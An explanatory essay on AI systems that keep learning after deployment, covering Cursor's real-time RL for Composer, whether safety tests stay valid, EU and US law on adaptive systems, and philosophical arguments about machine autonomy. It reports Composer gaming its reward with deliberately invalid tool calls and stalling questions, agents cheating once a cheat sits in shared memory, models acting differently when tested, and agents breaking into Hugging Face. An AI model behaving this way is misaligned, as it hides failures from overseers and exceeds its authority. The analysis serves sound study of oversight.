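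All of this relies on more feedback than users provide. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent made 16 scored attempts in each round, whereas a customer judges only one result. GRPO cannot learn from a single attempt because it has no others to compare it with. Tan and colleagues therefore let the agent practise when it is idle. It repeats the task in isolated copies of the original files and scores the new attempts itself, using the user's one judgement as a guide. In tests where an AI model played the user, this worked better than the alternatives they tried. However, if the agent misreads the user's judgement, it will practise the wrong thing.

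### Cursor's five-hour cycle

A company with enough users can collect millions of single judgements. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method. Developers usually train such models in simulated environments, but a simulation can imitate a computer much more accurately than it can imitate the person using it. Cursor therefore trains Composer on real users.

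Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from people's work with the current version. Software converts their reactions into rewards, based for instance on whether an edit stays in the code, and calculates an adjustment to all the weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its test suites and deploys it if nothing has got significantly worse. The process takes about five hours. The speed matters because the rewards are noisy and most useful for training the version that received them.

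Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users at the same time. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. Unlike most of the results above, these come from real work. The improvements are modest, and they are hard to judge further without the underlying rates or margins of error.

The model also learned two ways to exploit its reward. At first, Cursor threw out examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, so that the failure wouldn't count against it. Staff fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. More questions from an agent therefore don't necessarily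 indicate more care. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until staff noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use because real users complain, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. That is true of faults users notice, but most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. A subtle bug may take months to appear, so Composer could be rewarded for code that only looks right.

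Whether Composer learns by itself depends partly on what counts as the system. Each version has fixed weights, which do not change when a user corrects it. But the service as a whole adapts, up to 33 times a week. Nobody chooses the individual training examples, and users supply them without intending to train the model.

But Cursor's staff decided what counts as a reward, fixed it twice when it went wrong and chose the tests that a new version must pass. This is human-driven training on a short cycle. It would still be human-driven if no employee looked at a particular update, just as pretraining is when the software runs for weeks without intervention. That description would become less accurate if the system could also revise its own rewards and tests. The label matters in practice because some legal duties apply specifically to systems that keep learning.

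### Frontier models so far

As of early December 2026, no developer has announced a frontier model whose weights change while it serves users. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives an economic reason. Providers save money by running many people's requests together through one set of weights, and would lose much of that saving if each user had a separate set. Updating the shared weights avoids this cost, but then one customer's data can influence another's answers.

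Researchers are working on several ways to let AI systems keep learning after deployment. Titans, a design from Google, keeps the main weights fixed and adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when the input is surprising. The largest version had 760 million weights, far fewer than a frontier model. *CLaaS* (2026) updates an agent's weights behind an ordinary chat interface and reuses stored experience to learn from less data. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

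In November, Jiajun Fan and colleagues let an open model with 27 billion weights edit itself. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model examined its failures on mathematics problems and found an internal pattern that distinguished finished answers from those that ran out of space. It weakened that pattern in its own weights, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) thinks people may one day look back on Fan and colleagues' paper as a major turning point. It is new for a model to choose the change itself, but this model did so in a research session with graded answers, not while serving users.

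### Whether safety tests expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that tests done before release stop being valid once a model's weights change in use. A safety institute's report describes the model it tested, and people use that same model only if its weights stay fixed. If the model keeps learning after release, they use later versions that the report does not cover.

The Initiative imagines a coding assistant that refuses to write malware during testing. After release, some users object to its refusals, and most of them have good reasons, such as security work. If training rewards user satisfaction, the assistant will gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it. It may also learn about software vulnerabilities from experts who discuss them, or learn to be more careful when a request looks like a test. New learning could also erase its safety training,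 a problem called catastrophic forgetting, because both depend on the same weights.

These are scenarios rather than measurements, and in January the Initiative itself thought continual learning in frontier models was some way off. But Composer's questions to users are a mild real example. Rewards from live use changed how often the model acted, in a way its developers had not intended.

Testing every update before release, as Cursor does, keeps untested weights from reaching users. But a five-hour cycle has room only for quick automated tests, not for experts to spend weeks looking for dangerous abilities. Small losses can also add up. Suppose an update passes a refusal test if it scores no more than half a point below the previous version. After 33 updates, about a week's worth, the model could score more than 16 points lower without ever failing the test. Comparing each version with the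 one that experts originally tested would catch this.

The Initiative proposes something similar, a limit on how far a model may drift before it needs full testing again. Choosing what to measure is difficult. Paula and colleagues found that small models with a higher KL divergence from the original tended to be less accurate, but the correlation was −0.85 when the tasks came in one order and only −0.29 when they came in reverse. Qwen was an exception, as it drifted a good deal but improved. A model might also diverge little on ordinary questions but change a lot on the few that matter for safety.

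The Initiative treats memory as a different and easier case because someone can delete a stored document that causes harm, whereas removing a harmful pattern from the weights is like "brain surgery". Removing a single lesson from the weights is indeed hard, but a developer can go back to a saved copy, which loses everything the model has learned since. Deleting a note is not always enough. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) points out that a misleading note can spread errors through later retrievals, and other notes may already build on it.

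Memory also weakens the assumption that a test stays valid as long as the weights are fixed. An agent's behaviour depends on both θ and M, so it can change while θ stays the same. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, testing the agent with an empty memory would have badly underestimated what it could do later. Vaid's agents went from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating when their shared record contained an accepted cheat. A note that a user works in security could weaken refusals much as the Initiative fears, though only for the people who share that memory.

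The problem is smaller with memory, because clearing M restores exactly the agent that the institute tested, and Lenton and colleagues' results suggest that notes do little to give the model skills it lacks. Even so, an institute that wants to know how an agent will behave after six months would have to test it with six months of notes.

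## How laws separate autonomy from learning in use

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, treats autonomy and learning in use as separate properties and attaches different duties to each. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so it needs some autonomy but does not have to keep learning.

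### What the EU definition requires

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide a system's life into a building phase and a use phase. A system need not meet every part of the definition in both phases. A spam filter that learned from labelled emails and then stopped learning still counts as an AI system, because it acquired its ability to infer during the building phase.

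The threshold for autonomy is low. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Commission takes this to exclude only systems that people operate entirely by hand. On this reading, software is independent enough if it works out the output itself, even when a person supplies every input. A chatbot that does nothing between messages and an agent that works all night both meet the threshold.

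The Commission also explains that autonomy concerns how a system interacts with its environment, not which technique its developers used. The definition covers training under inference, an ability that can come from machine learning or from knowledge experts encoded by hand. It therefore deals separately with how a system was made, how independently it runs and whether it keeps learning.

The Act therefore probably excludes some very independent machines. For example, a simple thermostat follows rules that people alone defined, and the Act does not cover software that only executes such rules.

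Adaptiveness means "self-learning capabilities" that let a system's behaviour change while it is in use. The Commission describes it as closely related to autonomy but distinct from it. According to the guidelines, an adapted system may give different results for the same input. This is a poor test of adaptiveness, because a language model with fixed weights can also answer the same input differently. The guidelines also leave open whether an agent that saves notes is adaptive, since its behaviour changes in use but its weights do not.

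The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. In *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, Bertuzzi (2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition may not cover agents' autonomous actions. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the existing definitions cover agents, although agents are not a separate legal category. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

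### The OECD's broader autonomy

The EU definition closely follows the OECD's, but the OECD's 2024 explanatory memorandum counts the ability to "learn or act" without people as autonomy. If two systems act equally independently and only one keeps learning, that one could count as more autonomous under the OECD's wording, but the two would be equally autonomous under the EU's explanation.

The memorandum also notes that a model's weights usually stay fixed after deployment, so for most systems the word "learn" makes little difference. The word would matter in a law that required closer supervision of more autonomous systems. The speech recogniser that adapts to its owner's voice could then need more supervision just because it learns.

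### Duties that depend on autonomy or learning

The Act imposes no duties for most AI systems. The strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which a system can become in two ways. It can be, or be a safety component of, a product that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. Or the Act can list its intended purpose in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

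Neither route depends on how autonomous the system is. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on Annex III, human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk. A program that ranks job applicants is not exempt just because a manager makes the final choice.

A system's level of autonomy affects its provider's duties. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The oversight must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, so an agent that acts hundreds of times an hour would need a different arrangement from a program that waits for a person to approve each action.

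Article 15 places a separate duty on providers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use. They must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later receives.

Suppose a medical tool recommends scans, and only a scan can confirm a disease. Two groups of 1,000 patients each include 50 people with the disease. The tool recommends scans for 40 of the 50 in the first group but only 20 in the second. If doctors follow its advice, they will record the disease in 4% of the first group and 2% of the second, although the true rate is 5% in both. After retraining on those records, the tool would rate the second group as lower risk and might recommend even fewer scans for them. A tool with fixed weights could have the same bias, but its recommendations would not make it worse.

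### When a changed system counts as new

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with the same user. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

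A system that keeps learning might otherwise need constant reassessment, so Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider had already determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. The provider cannot list the system's future weights, but it can set limits on how the system's performance may change. Schnurr (2026) argues in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment to qualify for the exemption.

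Many ordinary updates are hard to classify. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer adds new data and video analysis and starts using the system to judge employees for promotion, this is likely a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider of the changed system and take on a provider's duties. It is less clear whether only retraining the system on the latest year of applications would count, though this might slightly change its accuracy for different groups. Lowering the score needed for the shortlist can also change the risks, even if the code and weights stay the same.

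A provider that writes a broad first assessment has more room for later changes but must examine more possibilities at the start.

Small updates can also add up to a substantial change even if none is substantial alone, so Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check their combined effect. Schnurr also warns that these checks would add to companies' costs and that an overly strict rule could discourage improvements. Apple and Microsoft are members of CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own. The concern about discouraging improvements is still reasonable, since a provider that fears a new assessment might delay fixing a known fault.

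### Which dates apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The definition of an AI system has applied since February 2025, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law cites delays in preparing technical standards and national assessment systems. The rules for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

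Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the definition of substantial modification is unchanged. The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI features that only make a machine more convenient or efficient, even inside a regulated product.

High-risk systems already on the market by a cut-off date are generally exempt from the Act unless their design later changes significantly. This could create a problem for older systems that keep learning, because they may never have had an assessment under the Act and so may lack a document showing which changes their providers had planned.

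### Planned changes to medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and a significant change can require another review. Since December 2022, American law has let the agency authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

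The FDA's guidance of December 2024 describes the three parts of a predetermined change control plan: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data, retraining, testing and the release of updates. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

For example, a company whose software looks for bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it when hospitals buy new scanners. The plan could require a test on 2,000 scans kept out of training and allow a release only if the software finds at least 95% of the bleeds, with no more false alarms than before. A version that also looks for tumours would fall outside the plan, however well it performed.

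A plan can cover both updates that staff install and updates that the software makes automatically. It must state whether every copy of the device will change in the same way or whether copies may adapt to a particular hospital or patient. If copies can adapt, two hospitals could start with identical software and end up with different weights, so one central test would no longer cover both.

The EU and American approaches both rely on limits set before the learning begins, but they differ in who checks those limits. The FDA itself reviews the plan. Under the AI Act, an outside body is involved in assessing many regulated products, but for most Annex III uses the provider does the assessment internally.

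### Liability for what a product learns

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation for harm and explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other circumstances, the effect of any ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. The list of circumstances does not mention autonomy. According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

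Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence would suit the manufacturer of a learning system, since the system's weights may have been harmless on the day of sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. A substantial modification, including one that results from continuous learning, can restart the ten-year period for bringing claims.

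The liability rules are stricter in one respect than the rules on assessment. A tool that changes within limits its manufacturer set in advance may need no new assessment under the AI Act, but the manufacturer may still be liable if the tool injures a patient because those limits were too loose.

### Two test cases

Suppose a company licenses an office agent and gives it wide authority, with access to staff email, personnel files and a payment account. The agent's weights are fixed, so it does not learn in use. Suppose also that a hospital uses a tool that reads X-rays and retrains itself every month but takes no action, since a doctor makes every diagnosis. Assume that EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess the hospital's tool, as it usually does for diagnostic software.

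| Rule | Office agent | X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| EU definition of an AI system | Covered | Covered |
| Human oversight | Only if it is high-risk | Required from August 2028 |
| Control of feedback loops | Does not apply while it learns nothing in use | Required from August 2028 |
| New assessment after an unplanned change | Only if it is high-risk | Required from August 2028 |
| FDA change plan | Does not apply | Available if the maker sells the tool in the US |
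| EU product liability | Covers injury and some private losses | Covers the same losses, and its ability to learn counts in judging defects |

**The office agent.** Most of the rules depend on what the agent is for. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A provider could still avoid the high-risk rules by clearly excluding such uses in all its materials.

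If the company then sets the agent up to rank job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But if a manager only asks the agent to clear a backlog in the personnel department, and the agent ranks the applicants as a step towards that without being told to, no person has chosen the high-risk purpose. Schnurr considers the rule on changed purposes poorly suited to this case and asks for guidance on who would be responsible. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft covers agents that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. This helps to classify the system but does not clearly settle who is responsible when the purpose emerges during the work.

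A wider gap is that giving an agent more authority does not by itself make it high-risk. An agent could do serious damage by emptying a payment account or deleting a company's database without being used in an area listed in Annex III. Giving new tools to an agent that is already high-risk could amount to a substantial modification, but that rule does not apply to other agents.

Other rules fill only part of this gap. Since August 2026, transparency duties have applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. Autonomy and tool use can lead the Commission to classify the underlying model as a systemic risk, and the model's provider must then manage that risk. Neither rule specifies which credentials the company may give the agent. Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the liability directive, which also excludes data used for professional purposes. The company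 would therefore have to rely on its contract or on national law to recover the cost of a deleted customer database.

More rules apply to the X-ray tool, although it does nothing without a doctor. In the United States, some software that only advises doctors is not legally a medical device, but that exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. In the EU, the doctor's presence can help satisfy the oversight requirement, provided the doctor can understand the advice and reject it.

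The exact European duties are still uncertain. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit some AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where.

A more difficult gap appears when several tools work together. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider retrains it on newer patients, within its plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. A given rating now describes a different group of patients than the alarm system's provider tested the alarms on, so they may become less reliable. The update needs no new assessment, and nobody has modified the alarm system.

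## Whether a system made by training can be autonomous

Under the EU's definition, software has some autonomy if it works out its output without a person doing so by hand. Philosophers usually mean something much more demanding. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and in philosophy it normally means governing oneself, which a thermostat does not do even if it runs all winter in an empty house. This meaning supports a short argument that no trained model is autonomous:

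1. An autonomous being governs itself by aims that are its own.
2. If a trained model has aims, other people put them there.
3. Aims that other people put there are not one's own.

So a trained model is not autonomous, however long it runs unattended.

Hakli and Mäkelä give a well-developed defence of this kind of argument in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. They mainly ask whether a robot could deserve blame, which they think requires autonomy.

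### Governing oneself and working unsupervised

Hakli and Mäkelä consider the roboticists' sense of autonomy irrelevant to moral responsibility, which philosophers typically tie to choosing one's goals and acting freely.

In people too, working unsupervised is different from governing oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) gives brainwashing and addiction as philosophers' favourite examples of threats to self-government. Someone who badly wants to stop taking a drug may take it anyway while spending a weekend alone, and so be unsupervised without being self-governing. A trainee surgeon who chose the career after long thought is self-governing, even if a senior colleague watches the trainee operate. Whether a coding agent works alone all night or has to wait for approval is therefore no evidence of whether it governs itself.

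The phrase "its own" is the harder part of premise 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the proposed conditions for autonomy into competency conditions, which require abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which require that the desires and values a person acts on are in some sense their own. Premise 1 depends on authenticity, but some philosophers treat autonomy as a set of abilities, above all the ability to respond to reasons. On their view, the argument fails at premise 1, because a system could respond well to reasons wherever its aims came from.

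According to the same entry, any theory of autonomy in its basic sense must count most adults as autonomous, because we hold most adults responsible and do not let others run their lives for them. A version of premise 3 that disqualifies everyone raised by parents must therefore be wrong.

### Whether training installs aims

Hakli and Mäkelä support premise 2 by arguing that without an objective, a robot would do nothing, not even learn. In reinforcement learning, the objective is a reward function. They treat this as a "pro-attitude", a philosopher's term that covers desires, values and preferences. A robot may learn behavior that its designers could not predict, but the reward function guides the learning, and the robot seems unable to get rid of that function.

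This fits some robots better than it fits a language model. In the training pipelines at Microsoft and NVIDIA, the reward formula is part of the training software, and the released model runs without it. The model keeps the dispositions that scored well in training, which may not match what the formula rewarded. The CoinRun agent, for example, was rewarded for collecting coins but learned to run to the right, so if it had an aim, the researchers caused that aim without choosing it.

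Some dispositions look installed, such as those that Anthropic set out in Claude's constitution. Dispositions from pretraining look least installed, since most of the people who wrote the text weren't thinking about giving a machine aims. Other habits are side effects of training, such as Composer's tendency to ask questions to put off risky edits.

"Other people put them there" can therefore mean either that people's actions caused the model's aims or that people chose those aims and trained the model to have them. The first is true of every trained model, but parents also cause many of their children's aims, so premise 3 looks far too strong on that reading. On the second reading, premise 3 is more believable, but premise 2 is true of only some aims. The argument works only if both premises use the same meaning.

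Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this problem by relying on the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of autonomy, on which a blind process can undermine autonomy just as another agent can. Their objection is then that the model had no control over how it got its aims and cannot get rid of them, whether or not anyone chose them. This is a better argument than the original, but they still have to explain how children, who also have no say in their first values, can grow up to be autonomous.

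### Accounts on which origin is irrelevant

On Harry Frankfurt's account, the origin of an aim does not matter. People act freely when the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by. Suppose two people have the same addiction, and one hates the craving while the other has thought about it and is content. On a strict version of this view, the second person is autonomous even if the craving is irresistible. Frankfurt wrote that how someone came to have a wholehearted desire "really does not matter", provided that the person's attitudes fit together reasonably well. Philosophers call such accounts structural, because they depend only on how a person's mind is arranged at the time of acting.

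Gerald Dworkin similarly defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and either identify with them or change them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites him for the idea that self-rule includes independence from manipulation by others, so his account is not purely structural.

If Frankfurt is right, premise 3 is false and training is no obstacle to autonomy. A model's autonomy would instead depend on whether it has attitudes towards its own aims, and whether the aims that move it fit those attitudes. Frankfurt would not object to an endorsement that came from training, provided it was real. But a model's statement that it endorses its values is poor evidence of a real endorsement, since developers can train it to write this whether or not it has the attitude.

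Cyr explains that the usual objection to structural accounts is that manipulated people can satisfy them. Suppose brainwashers make someone think a terrible crime is the best thing to do, and the person commits it wholeheartedly. Many people would not call the act free. Requiring a further level of approval does not help, because the brainwashers could have implanted that approval too, and the same is true of every level above it. Mele and John Christman avoid this regress by adding a condition about the person's past.

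### The philosopher with implanted values

Mele's best-known case, which Hakli and Mäkelä quote in full, is about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is just as talented but cares more about many other things, for reasons she has worked out over years of reflection. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to identify the values that make Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth does not know this has happened. She now loves long days in the office and, on reflection, approves of her new way of life as fully as Ann approves of hers.

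Ann and Beth are now alike in every relevant psychological respect. Yet Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, and only how they came to be this way could explain the difference. Frankfurt would have to accept that both are autonomous.

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, gives a more exact condition, though for responsibility and not for autonomy as such. The strongest cases involve a sudden reversal. An exceptionally kind person, who worked hard to become kind, goes to sleep and wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. Roughly, people are not responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

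- For years, their values ruled out even wanting to do it.
- They were responsible for having those values.
- Recent manipulation, without their consent, reversed the values and made the act attractive.
- They now cannot bring themselves to do otherwise, or could do so only because of other implanted values.

A trained model is not much like Ann, because it did not arrive at its values through years of reflection. It is not much like Beth either, whose case is disturbing partly because the dean destroyed values she had shaped for herself. A model starts with random weights, so pretraining destroys no such values, and post-training works on a text predictor with no settled way of life. The nearest equivalent to Beth's case would be if a company retrained an assistant with stable, kind habits to be ruthless. Even then, it is doubtful that the assistant was responsible for its earlier habits.

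Hakli and Mäkelä therefore turn to another of Mele's cases, in which a devil creates an agent with values it cannot get rid of. The devil has not overridden the agent's control over its own mind, because the agent had none before it existed, but Mele still counts the values as compelled. He extends this judgment to agents whose values someone engineers after they come into existence but before they have any control over their mental lives. Hakli and Mäkelä put robots in this group, and a trained model seems to belong there too.

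Mele also imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic with beliefs, desires and values already in place, and with a strong ability to drop any of them. Mele is not sure that such a being is possible, but if she is, she could be autonomous from her first moment. She has no more of a past than the devil's creature. The important difference is that she can give up her values and it cannot. So on one of the leading historical accounts of autonomy, being created with values already in place does not by itself prevent a being from governing itself.

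Whether a model resembles Athena or the devil's creature depends on the period considered. In an earlier paper, Mele calls a value unsheddable over a period if, roughly, the agent can neither eradicate nor significantly weaken it during that time. Over a month, a model with fixed weights looks like the devil's creature. Whatever it concludes about its values today, tomorrow's session starts from the same weights. It could leave itself a note, but the same weights would determine how it interpreted the note.

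Within one session, an argument in the context can change what a model does, sometimes a great deal. It is hard to tell whether the model has dropped a value for a good reason or is just following the latest text. Fan and colleagues' experiment, in which a model edited its own weights, offers little evidence on this question because the model was trying to get better at mathematics and had not come to doubt an aim.

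### Upbringing and design

People also get their characters from genes, upbringing and circumstances that they did not choose. Hakli and Mäkelä accept this, but reply that autonomy depends on the kind of outside influence, not on whether there was any. They imagine a tyrannical soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to have doubts, gives up almost everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. This is easy to believe of a person, but they question whether anyone can imagine a robot changing in this way, or a factory robot getting bored and taking up mathematics.

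The story supports a weaker claim than premise 3. The son's first values came from his father, but they could still have become his own if he had thought hard about them and kept them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about education, that a person would in effect be governed by her "programmers" if indoctrination took away her ability to question her own attitudes. A better third premise is therefore that aims an agent got from others are not its own if it cannot question them and give them up. This premise does not rule out autonomy for most adults, and it leaves open whether a machine could be autonomous.

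Children are still a problem for historical accounts. Michael McKenna argues that a child's first values are a matter of luck, so how the child got them has no bearing on the first acts for which the child is slightly responsible. Mele disagrees. He imagines Mickey, a kind little boy whom manipulators give a rascal's values overnight. The next morning, Mickey gleefully does something unkind. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him, even though he was not responsible for his old values. One reason is that Mickey had helped a little to form those earlier values by learning from the consequences of what he did.

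Reinforcement learning slightly resembles the way a child learns from its own attempts, because a model's weights also change with the results of what it tries. But a child keeps learning and can later question those early lessons, while a model's weights usually stop changing when training ends.

Philosophers also dispute whether a designer's intentions make a difference. In another of Mele's stories, a being called Diana, who knows everything about the state of her universe and its laws, designs Ernie so that he will perform a particular act thirty years later. John Martin Fischer replies that a creator's intentions are irrelevant, since Ernie's responsibility for the act would not be affected if an ordinary couple had conceived him in the hope that he would one day do it. Mele answers that Diana can do more than hope, because her knowledge lets her ensure the result. That difference may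 be relevant, but AI developers are not in Diana's position, because they have to test a model to find out what they have made, and it can still surprise them.

*Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis on the ethics of machines, bases the difference on causes instead of intentions. It holds that an agent is not autonomous over an action if the action's "causal source" is something another agent did. The source is the earlier factor that the action depends on most reliably when other circumstances vary. Suppose a model refuses to write malware. It would still have refused with somewhat different pretraining data or random starting weights, but not if staff had left refusals out of its training. The staff's decision to include refusals is then probably the source. The thesis concludes that design usually undermines autonomy but need not, since the actions of some designed agents could have their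 source in evolutionary forces instead of anyone's decisions.

This test separates most people from most machines, but it also implies, oddly, that trained models might be more autonomous where their training went wrong. A habit that staff worked hard to produce would count against a model's autonomy, whereas one that came from an accident in the data might not. The CoinRun agent could then have a better claim to autonomy when it ignored the coin than if it had learned to collect it.

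The thesis also suggests that trained systems defer to people in a way that undermines autonomy. It borrows an example from the philosopher Alison Hills, in which Eleanor accepts that eating meat is wrong simply because a trustworthy friend tells her so. Many philosophers find something lacking in this, and one explanation is that Eleanor's new belief does not express her own character. A model that treats its raters' scores as settling what is right would be in a similar position. But few people object when children learn morality this way, as long as they later think about it for themselves. The argument therefore depends again on whether a machine could reconsider its aims.

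### Whether an AI could change its final goals

Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that a system made by training could be autonomous. Totschnig calls an AI fully autonomous if it decides its own ultimate goal, and defends this only as a general possibility, not as something engineers could build today.

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have both defended the opposing view. They argue that a rational agent judges every action by its current final goal. Changing that goal would make it less likely to be achieved, so the agent will never choose to change it. In Bostrom's scenario, a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paper clips ends up turning the entire universe into them. It never drops the goal because doing so would at no point lead to more paper clips.

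People do sometimes change what they live for, for example by leaving a political cause to devote themselves to their family. Defenders of the argument reply that such people never had a final goal, because the human mind is a muddle of instincts and social influences, whereas engineers can give a machine a single, well-defined goal. Totschnig grants that this reply has some force. It is weaker for a language model, which has no explicit final goal either. Its dispositions come from trillions of tokens of other people's writing and several different rewards, so it looks more like a human than like the paper-clip maker.

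Totschnig's own argument is that an agent's goals depend on its understanding of the world in two ways. First, the agent has to interpret what its goal means. If an AI making paper clips has used up all the paper and everyone who might want to clip it, a bent piece of wire may no longer count as a paper clip. An AI that decided it didn't would stop well before it had converted the universe. More technical wording only postpones the problem, because technical terms depend on theories that may turn out to be false. An agent told to produce phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off, would now have to work out what its instructions could mean.

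The second argument is about whether a goal is worth having. Totschnig argues that a general AI would understand that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, so it would keep the goal it was given only if that goal seemed valid. Totschnig calls this argument incontrovertible, but an AI could understand that goals need a justification, and even write a good essay on the subject, without being moved to check its own. The argument about meaning also has a gap, because reinterpreting an instruction is not obviously the same as choosing one's own goal.

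In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a published reply, the computer scientist Dennis (2020) criticizes both sides. Dennis argues that the case for goals being final assumes a perfect reasoner. A perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world, so every real agent can misjudge the effects of its actions, including the effects on its own goal. An agent with limited time may also settle for an action that is good enough, and might then change its goal on purpose. This is a strong reply to Bostrom, but an agent that loses its goal through a miscalculation has hardly governed itself.

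Dennis also doubts that full autonomy requires a changeable final goal. Suppose an AI always seeks the good of humanity but adopts and drops its lesser goals as circumstances change. It makes paper clips until there are enough, then turns to something more useful. Many people would call it fully autonomous. Many people also have a commitment they could never bring themselves to give up, and strict structuralists see no loss of autonomy in that. If the structuralists are right, even the improved version of premise 3 is too strict.

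Segerdahl (2022), who discusses Totschnig's paper on a research ethics blog, is suspicious of the whole debate because both sides seem to assume that we should project some human self-image onto future AI, and disagree only about which one. Totschnig's opponents picture a future AI as one of today's machines, while Totschnig proposes picturing it as a general intelligence like our own. Segerdahl asks whether that is a meaningful aim. The same doubt applies to the three-premise argument, since the idea of an aim being "one's own" developed for people, who have a childhood to look back on.

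### What follows if the argument is sound

The argument's defenders are right that current models, whose weights are fixed, have no reliable way to give up an aim they have come to reject, and that developers decide what the next version will value.

The critics are right that this is a fact about how companies now build and run models, not about training itself. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen, 2025) describes an imaginary agent, Artemis, who might be a robot, and sets out conditions that would be enough to make her autonomous. She can reflect rationally and act on her judgements about what is good. Those judgements and her factual beliefs are reasonably reliable. She also has the right kind of history, which might mean that no process has bypassed her control over her own mind and left her with values she cannot shed. None of these conditions excludes a system because it was trained,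 although Mogensen thinks the required rationality may need consciousness.

If Hakli and Mäkelä's argument is sound, engineering a robot's character undermines its responsibility for what it does, however sophisticated it becomes. This would affect whether the robot can be blamed. They present the argument as support for a common intuition, not as a final answer. The argument could also affect how people ought to treat AI systems, since Mogensen argues that a being can deserve respect because it is autonomous, even if it is incapable of happiness or suffering.

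But the argument gives no reason to expect a trained system to stay idle or harmless when nobody is watching. Its premises concern where aims come from, and they apply equally to a model with no tools and to an agent with the password to a company's bank account. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so whether or not their aims were their own. If Beth's dean had wanted a burglar instead of a philosopher, then by Mele's account she would not be governing herself when she broke into a house. She would still be working without supervision, and the owners would lose as much as if she were governing herself.
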